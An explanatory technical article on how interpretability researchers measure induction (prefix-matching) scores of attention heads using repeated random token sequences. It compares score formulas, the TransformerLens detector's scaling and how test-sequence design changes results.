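# Induction and prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens

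## Attention heads, induction and the repeated-token test

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model that continues patterns by copying. When a token appears for the second time in a text, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. The induction score, or prefix-matching score, measures how closely a head fits this description. Researchers feed the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block, then average the head's attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

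Induction heads attract interest because they may supply most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text grows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) presented what they call preliminary and indirect evidence for this claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Testing the claim requires telling induction heads apart from all the others, and the largest model in that paper has 1,600 heads. The repeated random sequence became the usual way to do this and is still in use. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, using random speech tokens as well as random text tokens.

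### Tokens, prediction and loss

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. It can split the same word differently depending on what comes before it. In the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At every position, the model computes a number called a logit for each vocabulary entry, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

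Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in 50,000 gives 10.8. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probabilities, so a fall of 0.4 nats means the probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high. On a sequence of tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average less than 10.8 nats over the first block. The second block repeats the first, so any large fall in loss there has to come from the model using the repetition.

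### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. It begins as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. A standard layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

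A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To attend from a given position, called the query position, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at every key position, which in these models means the query position itself and all earlier ones. It scales these scores and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If one score is 4 and three others are 0, the position with the score of 4 gets a weight of about 0.95 and the other three share the rest. The attention pattern is the full table of these weights, with one row for each query position, and each row sums to 1. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query position.

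The pattern therefore determines where the head reads, and the output is what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. Different weights govern them, and a researcher can freeze the pattern and study the output alone. A large weight in the pattern does not, then, prove a large effect. Each row must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to match must still attend somewhere. In the two-layer models of 2021, induction heads that find no earlier occurrence of the current token attend to the start token, a special token placed before the text, and contribute almost nothing.

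### The induction rule and the two-head circuit

Given the tokens A B ... A, the induction rule predicts B. For example, if each word in the unfinished sentence "Clara Novak missed the train, so Clara" is one token, the rule finds the earlier "Clara" and predicts the token after it, "Novak". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) state the rule formally in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*: the output for each token is the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank symbol if there was none.

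The rule applies whatever A and B are, unlike a memorised table of word pairs. It can also lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the short period of training in which induction heads form. The model became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

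This rule is difficult for an attention head to follow. The query comes from "Clara", but the head should attend to the position holding "Novak", a token that does not resemble "Clara". The simplest solution uses two heads in different layers.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it, and writes the identity of that token into the residual stream. The position of "Novak" now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by Clara", alongside its own identity.
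2. An induction head in a later layer computes its keys from these marks. At the second "Clara", its query matches the mark at "Novak", and most of the attention goes there.
3. The output of the induction head raises the logit of the token at the attended position, and "Novak" becomes a more probable continuation.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. The identity of the attended token affects what the second head writes but has almost no effect on its attention pattern.

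Independent work supports this account, though the textbook rule describes most rather than all of what these heads contribute. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on two-layer models in which his group had replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised versions. The group measured how much of the increase in loss from removing a head entirely was recovered by its idealised version. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact A B ... A matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched on two preceding tokens recovered a further 10%.

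Larger models show the same division of labour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) analyses the language model GPT-2 small and finds the strongest previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, and two induction heads in layers 5 and 6. The previous-token heads come first, which fits the induction circuit, but order alone cannot establish how the heads connect.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

A first-layer head receives only the tokens and their positions. Its attention score for a key position can depend on the token there but not on the token before it, because no earlier head has copied that information to the key position. One-layer models can imitate induction in particular cases. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at the fragment "R", attend back to the whole token " Ralph" and predict "alph". Such heads rely on associations between specific tokens learned in training, whereas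 the two-layer circuit works for pairs that never appeared together in training.

Sanford and colleagues prove that the obstacle is general. They define a transformer's size as the product of its number of heads, its embedding dimension and its bits of numerical precision. A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task must grow in size in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay constant while the precision grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, provided the vocabulary size does not exceed that length.

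The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds the number of one place in that string, and Bob must work out the bit at that place from a single message sent by Alice. Alice cannot guarantee this with fewer than k bits. To connect this problem to induction, the two write a joint sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second position, Bob puts a question mark directly before the bit he wants, and another question mark ends the sequence. The induction rule, applied to the final question mark, returns Bob's bit. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's tokens affect the output at that last position only through one weighted sum and one normalising term per head, so Alice could send those numbers instead of her string. If a small model could apply the induction rule, her message would be shorter than k bits, which is impossible. The theorem does not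 rule out a one-layer model that is large relative to its input.

Olsson and colleagues tested the same point by altering the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the previous one. This gives a single layer the shifted key it otherwise lacks. One-layer models with this change developed the marked improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models do not show.

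### From reading weights to testing behaviour

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads largely by examining the weights. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which let them multiply the weight matrices along each path through the network and inspect the result. They summarised each head with two quantities based on eigenvalues. The first indicates whether attending to a token tends to raise that token's probability, and the second indicates whether the query matches a key shifted by one position. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had very high values for both.

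Repeated random tokens were already used in that work to check the theory. The heads were run on a random sequence repeated three times, described there as "likely the hardest test one can give them", and they showed the predicted pattern.

The 2022 paper reversed the roles of the two methods. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, most of which had MLP blocks. These blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, and they apply a nonlinear function between one layer's heads and the next, so the earlier method of multiplying matrices along a path no longer gives a full account. The authors also conceded that their previous definition had been vague, since the name covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence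 of tokens. The head must exhibit two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

A behavioural definition applies to a model of any size and does not specify the circuit that produces the behaviour. This is an advantage because Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour. However, it also means that a high score does not guarantee any particular circuit. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues confirmed that their behavioural scores correlate well with measures taken from the weights. They had no such check for large models, so inferring the two-head circuit from a high score in a large model relies on extrapolating from small ones.

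### Why the tokens are random

Ordinary text makes a poor test because different heads can produce the same attention pattern on it for different reasons. If a passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" because it followed "Mrs" before. A simpler copying head, which attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, may also attend to "Dursley" because surnames are plausible after "Mrs". It would do so even if the name had first appeared without a title. Copying heads are common, making up 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model by the eigenvalue measure of Elhage and colleagues.

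Random tokens remove this ambiguity. If the block "lamp seven Oslo because green" is repeated, the induction rule points to "because" at the second "Oslo". English statistics don't favour "because" after "Oslo", so the only evidence that it will come next is the earlier copy. A head that selects plausible continuations should therefore not attend to that token, except through accidental fits between tokens, which average out over many random blocks. Olsson and colleagues say they chose such sequences because success on them shows reliance on induction rather than on a heuristic about which words go together. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), which compares attention heads with models of human recall, uses repeated random tokens partly for the same reason.

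This control makes the test less realistic, since hardly any text that a model processes in use resembles a string of unrelated tokens. The score records where a head attends and does not measure the copying half of the definition. The cut-off also needs a justification, because Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of values, although a clear subset of heads scored far above chance. It remains to be shown whether a head that follows the rule on random tokens does the same on ordinary text.

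## How the score is computed

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, ran the repeated-token test on about 40 open-source models and published the scores as heat maps in *Induction Mosaic*. Each heat map shows one model, with a cell for each head and the layers along the horizontal axis. Nanda describes the calculation there in one sentence.

To reproduce a score, a reader also needs to know which query positions to include, what to do when a token has several earlier occurrences, and what to divide by. Researchers have made these choices differently, sometimes while using the same name for the score, and the same head can score 0.85 by one method and 0.26 by another.

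### The formula for two copies

The input is a start token followed by two copies of the same block of N random tokens. The start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to N, and the second copy fills positions N + 1 to 2N. The researcher runs the model on the whole sequence in one pass and records the attention pattern of every head. Let a(t, j) be the weight a head gives to key position j from query position t. This is the weight after the softmax, so it lies between 0 and 1.

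A token at position t in the second copy first appeared N places earlier, at t − N. The token that followed it there is at t − N + 1, and this is the target. The induction score is the average attention to the target over all N queries in the second copy:

score = (1/N) × [a(N + 1, 2) + a(N + 2, 3) + ... + a(2N, N + 1)]

Researchers then average the result over several random sequences. The score ranges from 0, for a head that never attends to the target, to 1, for a head that always gives it full attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores about ln(2)/N, where N is the number of tokens in the block, or roughly 0.014 for a block of 50 tokens. Intermediate scores are ambiguous because a score of 0.5 can come from a head that gives every target half its attention, or from one that gives full attention to half the targets and none to the rest.

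For example, if the block is three tokens long, the sequence is a start token followed by A B C A B C. The first copy occupies positions 1 to 3, and the second occupies positions 4 to 6.

- At position 4 the current token is A. The earlier A is at position 1, so the target is the B at position 2.
- At position 5 the current token is B, and the target is the C at position 3.
- At position 6 the current token is C. The earlier C is at position 3, so the target is the second A, at position 4.

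Suppose a head gives these targets weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Its score is 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.80.

The last query differs from the others because its target lies in the second copy instead of the first. The induction rule still applies to it, but some researchers leave it out. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) sum over positions N + 1 to 2N − 1 and divide by N − 1 in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, which looks for the heads that allow a language model with frozen weights to transcribe speech. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a study of the order in which models recall tokens. With this formula, the head in the example scores 0.85.

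Whether to leave out one query hardly matters with realistic blocks, because it changes the average by at most 1/N for a block of N tokens. This limit is 0.02 for the 50-token blocks of Fedorchenko and Alumäe and 0.001 for the 1,000-token blocks of Bajaj and colleagues.

The formula also assumes that no token occurs twice within a block, but independent random draws can violate this. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about one in 40 blocks of 50 tokens contains an accidental repeat. The repeated token then has more than one earlier successor, and the formula counts only one of them. The effect on the average is negligible at this length.

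### Averaging a whole diagonal

Every target lies N − 1 places before its query, so in an attention pattern with queries as rows and keys as columns, the targets fall on a line parallel to the main diagonal. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* shows this line, called an "induction stripe", for a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Numerical libraries can extract and average such a diagonal in one line of code, which makes the score easy to compute.

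However, the diagonal begins two entries too early. With a start token, the pattern has 2N + 1 rows and the diagonal has N + 2 entries. The first two entries, the weights from position N − 1 to the start token and from position N to position 1, are not induction targets because both queries are in the first copy, where no token has an earlier occurrence to match.

In the three-token example, the extra entries run from position 2 to position 0 and from position 3 to position 1. If the head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.05, the average over the diagonal is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.67, well below the correct 0.80. A weight of 0.9 on the start token is realistic, because the GPT-2 head with the induction stripe attends mostly to it throughout the first copy. Induction heads in the two-layer models of 2021 also attended mostly to the start token when there was no match.

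The error shrinks as blocks get longer. With the same two extra weights and N = 50, a head with a true score of 0.80 gets 0.79, and no head's score can be off by more than 2/52, or about 0.04. Dropping the first two entries of the diagonal removes the error. Without a start token, the diagonal has N + 1 entries and only the first needs to be dropped.

Choosing the wrong diagonal is a more serious mistake. The diagonal N places back, directly beside the induction stripe, shows each token's attention to the earlier copy of itself, which is the pattern of a duplicate-token head. If the offset is off by one in that direction, the score measures duplicate-token attention instead of induction, and a perfect induction head scores near 0.

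### Four copies and the 0.5 ceiling

Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and placed four copies of this block after a start token, for a total of 101 positions. They averaged each head's score over 10 such sequences. The test takes little compute, so they could run it on every saved snapshot of their models during training, including 200 snapshots for each of twelve small models. Removing heads one at a time takes much more compute, and they did this only in the small models.

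With four copies, a token can have more than one earlier occurrence and therefore more than one target. The paper describes the score as the average of all attention entries from a token to the relevant tokens in earlier repeats. If that description is taken literally, the score cannot exceed 0.5.

Each of the 25 tokens has one target when it appears in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, which makes six entries across three queries. Each query's row of the attention pattern sums to 1, so even a perfect head can place a total of only 3 on those six entries, an average of 0.5. For k copies the maximum average is 2/k, so a perfect head can reach 1 when there are only two copies.

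Olsson and colleagues report scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94 for three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. Averaging over every matching entry could not have produced these scores. They probably added up each query's attention to all its targets and then averaged over the queries, which gives a score between 0 and 1. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since they do not describe such a step. Counting only attention to the most recent earlier copy could also give a score of 0.94, but it fits their phrase "earlier repeats" less well.

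The difference affects the scores of heads that divide their attention among copies. For example, if a head places 0.9 of its attention on the targets and splits it equally among them, summing over the copies gives a score of 0.9. Counting only the most recent copy gives 0.9, 0.45 and 0.3 in the three later copies, which average 0.55. The literal average over all entries is 0.45. With two copies, all three methods give 0.9, so two-copy scores are easier to compare across papers.

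### "Preceded by" and "followed by"

In September 2022, six months after publication, Olsson and colleagues revised their description of prefix matching, changing tokens "preceded by" the current token to tokens "followed by" it. The change log lists this as a correction.

The original wording was right. In the sequence A B C A B C, the target at the second B is the first C (position 3), which is preceded by B. Read literally, the revised definition instead makes the target the earlier token followed by B, which is the first A (position 1).

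The next sentence of the definition correctly states that the head "attends to the token which induction would suggest comes next". The introduction to the HTML version by Olsson and colleagues also correctly describes an induction head as finding "tokens preceded by the present token". But the reversed wording recurs in the methods, in the summary of the prefix-matching test and in the instructions for averaging. Another sentence there has the head attending to earlier instances of the current token, which would be position 2. A programmer working from isolated sentences could therefore choose any of three positions, only one of which is correct.

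The published scores almost certainly used the right one. Olsson and colleagues compared them with a second measure of prefix matching that they calculated from the weights of their small models, in four steps:

1. They measured how strongly each head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token on an example text.
2. For each of these earlier heads, they computed a matrix describing how the current token matches the information that the earlier head has copied forward.
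3. They combined the matrices, giving more weight to the heads that attend more consistently to the previous token.
4. They took the trace of the combined matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

A large positive trace indicates that the head matches the current token against the token just before each key position, so it attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the test had measured attention to the token before that occurrence, heads with a large trace would have scored low. Instead, the trace and the test scores correlated well.

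An early replication by Tom Lieberum also followed the intended meaning. In a comment published with the paper, he restated the criterion as attention from the last A to the earlier B in a sequence A B ... A. He used it to identify likely induction heads in publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models.

### Different quantities under one name

Confusion over the target position reappears in later work. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters through training. It attributes its "prefix matching score" to the 2022 paper, but defines it as the attention from the second A to the first A. This definition measures duplicate-token attention, so a perfect induction head would score 0.

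Their test sequences also differ. Each of the 10,000 fixed sequences has 128 tokens, beginning with a start token. A token A appears at a random position in the first half, directly followed by a token B, and A appears again in the second half. The other tokens are random, excluding A and B. Each sequence contributes only one attention weight to the average, whereas a repeated block contributes one for almost every token in the second copy.

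The results suggest that the printed definition is wrong but the scores were measured correctly. During training, the score rises for two second-layer heads that read the output of previous-token heads in the first layer, and the in-context learning score improves during the same stage. This is the expected behaviour of induction heads, which should attend to B. The test design also suggests that the score measures attention to B, because there would otherwise be little reason to place B after the first A and exclude it from the rest of the sequence. A researcher who implemented the printed definition would rank duplicate-token heads at the top and miss the induction heads.

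Bajaj and colleagues, by contrast, give a standard formula, but their reported values are hard to reconcile with it. They tested eight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and the models' mean induction scores range from 0.26 to 0.54. The base version of Mistral has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of only 0.06. Under the printed formula, the typical head in that model would put more than half its attention on a single position out of more than a thousand. Attention spread evenly would put about 0.0007 on each position.

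Nearly every head in Mistral would then be a strong induction head, which conflicts with the pattern in other models, where a small group of heads stands out. The formula most likely omits a step in the calculation, such as a rescaling. The ranking of the heads still appears to be informative, since removing the highest-scoring ones reduced the models' tendency to continue a sequence in order more than removing random heads did. However, a cut-off based on the absolute values could not be applied to scores from another study.

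### The detector in TransformerLens

Many researchers compute the score with existing code. TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the internals of language models, includes a function for detecting induction heads. *transformer_lens.head_detector module* documents the function, and *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) lists its code. Under the default settings, a perfect induction head scores just under 0.5 on two copies of a random token sequence.

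The function compares each attention pattern with a detection pattern, a table of the same size with a 1 wherever an induction head should attend and a 0 everywhere else. To build this table, the code marks every pair of different positions that hold the same token. It then moves each mark one column to the right, so that it falls on the token after the earlier occurrence. If a token has several earlier occurrences, the table has a mark for each.

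The default measure, "mul", multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the total attention in the pattern. The documentation describes the result as the fraction of the head's attention that falls on the marked pairs. Each of the 2N + 1 rows adds 1 to the total, but only the N rows in the second copy contain a target, so a perfect head scores N/(2N + 1). This is 0.43 for a block of three tokens and 0.495 for a block of 50. Any other head gets its ordinary induction score multiplied by the same fraction, so the head in the worked example gets 0.34 instead of 0.80.

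The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the two tables, divides by the number of rows and subtracts the result from 1. If a head gives its target a weight of a, the target entry is too low by 1 − a and the other entries in that row are too high by the same total, so the row contributes 2(1 − a) to the sum. Each of the N + 1 rows without a target contributes 1, wherever the head attends. A perfect head again reaches N/(2N + 1), although the documentation gives 1 as the value for a perfect match. A head with an ordinary score of 0.5 gets 0, and one that never attends to a target gets about −0.5.

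According to the TransformerLens documentation, "mul" is better for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, because "abs" can test a predicted division of attention, such as 0.2 to one position and 0.8 to another. This advantage disappears on two copies of a block of distinct tokens, where each row has at most one target, with a predicted weight of 1. The "abs" score is then 2 × "mul" − N/(2N + 1), so both measures rank the heads in the same order.

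With four copies, "abs" becomes misleading. A row in the fourth copy has three marks, each with a target attention of 1, but the head's attention across the row sums to only 1. The resulting penalties cancel the credit for attending to the right places, so a head that always puts all its attention on the targets scores exactly 0.

The detector has one option to exclude attention to the start token and another to exclude attention from a position to itself. If a perfect head attends to the start token whenever it has nothing to match, excluding that attention raises the head's score to 1 under both measures.

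Under "mul", however, this option also removes the excluded attention from the total in the denominator. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the start token in the first copy, then 98% on the start token and 2% on the targets in the second. Its ordinary induction score is 0.02, but the detector returns 1 because all the remaining attention falls on targets. With this setting, the result measures how a head distributes its remaining attention, so it can be high even when the head barely attends to the targets.

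The following table compares the methods on a two-copy sequence with a start token. The worked example is the three-token head with weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. In the second copy, its remaining attention goes to the start token, which also receives 0.9 of the attention at each position in the first copy. The last two columns use blocks of 50 tokens. The perfect head attends to the start token when it has no match, and the idle head always does.

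| Method | Worked example | Perfect head | Idle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over N queries | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average without the last query | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average over the whole diagonal | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Detector, "mul" | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Detector, "abs" | 0.26 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Detector, "mul", start token excluded | 0.89 | 1.00 | undefined (0/0) |
| Detector, "abs", start token excluded | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

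The last two rows show how much the exclusion changes the scale. Under "abs" with the start token excluded, an idle head scores 0.505, slightly more than the 0.495 that a perfect head scores without the exclusion. A study that reports a detector score therefore needs to state the measure and options it used. Studies that use only the order of the heads are less affected. Fedorchenko and Alumäe, for example, take the highest-scoring heads in each model, and multiplying every score by the same constant would not change their selection.

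The function accepts text instead of token IDs, so a researcher running the standard test must convert the random tokens to text, which the tokenizer then splits again. The tokenizer may produce different tokens from the ones the researcher drew. The detection pattern still matches the tokens the model receives, but the two copies in the sequence may no longer be identical.

Averaging over several texts can also produce misleading scores. When a researcher supplies a list of texts and asks for the built-in induction pattern, the TransformerLens code calls the function again for each text without passing on the chosen options. Each call uses the default settings, "mul" with no exclusions, and gives no warning. Even a researcher who asked to exclude the start token will therefore see perfect induction heads score just under 0.5.

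## How the choice of test sequence changes the score

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same head and get different scores because they built the test sequence differently. They may differ in whether they prepend a start token, which tokens they draw, how long they make the block and how often they repeat it. Some of these choices shift the score in a predictable direction, while others have several effects that partly cancel out.

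### The start token

Olsson and colleagues placed a start token before the repeated blocks in their prefix-matching test but forgot it in their separate copying test. They admit the mistake in a footnote and explain that, without a start token, some heads that matched prefixes on real data got anomalously low scores on the test sequences.

They give no cause, but attention heads tend to put unused attention on the first position, which suggests one. Removing the start token cannot lower the score directly, because the softmax then has one fewer competitor and the target's share should rise. The drop more likely starts in earlier layers. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post about a two-layer attention-only model, shows a previous-token head that divides most of its attention between the previous token and the start token. Without a start token, the head has to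 put its unused attention on ordinary tokens, so it copies their identities forward along with that of the previous token and gives the induction head a noisier signal to match against.

The same post reports a more drastic failure at a single position. When the pair A B came directly after the start token, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 at the next A. When A was itself the first token, the probability fell to 0.0000072. In a two-copy test without a start token, only the first query of the second copy relies on that position, so this failure lowers the score by at most 0.04 for a block of 25 tokens. A larger drop would require the wider disturbance in the earlier layers. The post's author suspects that the model fails because its training sequences began with a start token, so the score may drop less for a model trained without one.

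### Common, rare and filtered tokens

The simplest way to build a block is to draw token IDs uniformly from the whole vocabulary, which is mostly uncommon words and fragments. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial for a library used in interpretability research, warns that Google's Gemma model "tends to get confused" by such draws because it learned from natural text. The tutorial uses random digits instead, but does not measure the confusion.

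Many researchers filter the vocabulary. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of a 66-billion-parameter model, ranks the tokens by frequency and removes 4% at each end. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses the same cut. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this removes 2,000 very common tokens, which some heads may treat specially, and 2,000 that the model has hardly seen. However, removing the same number from each end doesn't change the median token, so most of the tokens drawn are still uncommon.

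In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) measured how token rarity affects copying in Pythia, a family of open models. They gave each model ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first ten again, and checked whether the model ranked the target as the most probable next token. They estimated rarity from a token's index in the tokenizer, since the algorithm that builds the vocabulary tends to add common strings first. Accuracy fell as the index rose, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.76 in the models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. On common whole words, models with at least 410 million parameters were right 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

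Niu and colleagues say this refutes the claim by Olsson and colleagues that the induction rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". The refutation is weaker than it sounds, because Olsson and colleagues allowed in a footnote that some heads may specialise in certain tokens, and because a strong correlation shows that accuracy declines consistently, not by how much. The experiment also measured the model's final prediction, and the model may predict a common token instead of a rare one even when the induction head attends to the right position. Induction scores could plausibly be lower on rare tokens, but this experiment did not measure them.

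Frequency may not be the only cause, because whole words did better than every index range, including the one with the most common tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model copied common tokens much better than rare ones after 1,000 training steps, but most of that difference had disappeared by steps 2,000 to 4,000. If attention follows the same pattern, a researcher who tests with common tokens will date the appearance of induction heads slightly earlier than one who tests with rare tokens.

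Restricting the draw to common words should therefore give the highest scores. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* uses the 100 most common English tokens that begin with a space, and Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 common tokens. However, common words bring back some of the associations that random tokens are meant to remove. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of "blue" followed by "sky". In their recall experiment, they averaged the results over 5,000 random orders of the same words, and the averaged probabilities were flat at most positions.

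### Repeats inside the block

A small vocabulary also makes it more likely that a token occurs twice within one block. Repeats are rare in blocks of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, but with a vocabulary of only 1,000, about 70% of blocks that length contain at least one. Repeats are also more likely in longer blocks. A block of 1,000 independent draws from 50,000 tokens contains about ten repeated pairs on average.

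The digits in the Penzai tutorial are an extreme case. The block is 01976954310149754605, in which every digit present except 3 appears at least twice. The digit 1 is followed by 9, then 0, then 4, so matching only the current token does not determine which of these comes next. A head that matches this way and divides its attention equally among all the earlier successors follows the induction rule perfectly but scores only 0.33 on the standard diagonal. The model can do better by matching several digits at once. Its accuracy was about 5% to 10% in the first copy and rose to between 80% and 100% after the first four digits of the second.

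*Rethinking the Role of Scale* avoids the problem by drawing tokens without replacement. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) instead counts every valid successor, using a table of targets like the one in the TransformerLens detector. Under this rule, the head in the digit example would get full credit for its attention, even though it often attends to the wrong continuation.

### Block length and number of copies

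Block length varies by a factor of 40 across the settings in use. The last column of the table gives the distance from a query back to the most recent target.

| Study | Tokens in block | Copies | Total tokens | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 100 | 24 |
| *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* | 25 to 223 | 4 | 100 to 892 | 24 to 222 |
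| *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* | 50 | 4 | 200 | 49 |
| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | 50 | 4 | 200 | 49 |
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 | 2 | 100 | 49 |
| *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* | 100 | 2 | 200 | 99 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 999 |

A longer block tends to lower the score because the softmax divides attention among more positions. Suppose a head gives the target a logit of 7 and every other position a logit of 0. Halfway through the second copy of a 50-token block, the target gets a weight of 0.94. At the same point in a 1,000-token block, it gets only 0.42, although the head matches just as well. Real heads do not give all the wrong positions the same logit, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

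A longer block also gives heads more context to match. The first token of the second copy matches a single earlier token, the next completes a two-token match, and so on. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match several preceding tokens, and these heads need a few positions in the second copy before they can locate the corresponding place in the first. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of match length on ordinary prose. At the same distance, a position after a two-token match received more than twice the attention of one after a single-token match, and a position after a three-token match received still more. In some heads, going from one matching token to two increased attention about tenfold.

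Queries with short matches therefore lower the average, but they make up a smaller share of a longer test. With two copies of a 25-token block, one query in 25 has only a single-token match, compared with one in 1,000 with the blocks of Bajaj and colleagues. Adding copies also reduces this share. By the start of the third copy, the whole second copy has matched the first, so even the third copy's first token completes a 26-token match. With four copies of 25 tokens, one query in 75 has only a single-token match.

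The test of Hoogland and colleagues plants one pair A B in random filler and then repeats only the A, so a head can match only a single token. A head that needs two matching tokens can score high on repeated blocks and near 0 on this test.

It is hard to predict whether the extra context or the extra competition matters more. When Niu and colleagues lengthened both the pattern and the gap from 5 tokens to 20, the accuracy of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model rose from 45% to 60%. The longer match outweighed the greater distance there, but the result is for accuracy in a small model at short range and cannot be extended to attention across 1,000 tokens.

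### Recency among several earlier copies

With more than two copies, a head has several possible targets. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, another blog post on the two-layer model, tests this case with sequences in which A is followed first by B and later by C, then appears a third time at position 12. The post varies the position of the second A and averages 2,000 random samples for each placement. When the second A was at least five positions before the last one, the model gave B and C roughly equal probabilities. When it was within four positions, the probability of C rose clearly, while B's stayed about the same. The induction head also attended more to C.

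The head favoured recent positions even when there was nothing to match, and a noisier version of the trend appeared across 48 random tokens. The trend remained when the author removed the positional embeddings, which encode each token's position. The author tentatively suggests that first-layer heads average over all the tokens so far, and an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few. The size of these heads' output therefore varies with position, which could affect the attention scores in the second layer.

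This evidence comes from one small model. The strongest effect also covers only four positions, whereas the nearest target in a repeated block of 25 tokens is 24 positions away. Bajaj and colleagues gave much larger models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) a list of 500 words followed by a repeat of one from the middle. The models then assigned slightly higher probabilities to words near the end of the list, which is a recency effect. However, they measured the models' output, and their test contained no competing copies.

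A strong preference for recent copies can change a head's score considerably without affecting what the model predicts on a standard test, since the same token comes next in every copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* defines the target as the token after the first occurrence. Under that definition, a head that always attends to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence would score 1 with two copies but only 0.33 with four, because it would attend to the target in the second copy but not in the third or fourth.

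### Text tokens and speech tokens

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* tested whether the type of token matters by scoring the same heads on three kinds of random sequence. The model was SpiritLM, which is the text model Llama-2-7B trained further on a mixture of text and speech. Each speech token stands for 25 milliseconds of audio. One test used a block of 50 text tokens, another used 50 speech tokens, and the third mixed 25 of each in random order. Each block was repeated four times, and the scores are averages over 25 sequences.

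The scores were distributed similarly across the heads in all three tests. This suggests that much of the matching works for both text and speech tokens, which supports the idea that induction does not depend on particular token pairs. However, the strength of the scores varied with the input, so a cut-off chosen on text may select a different number of heads on speech.

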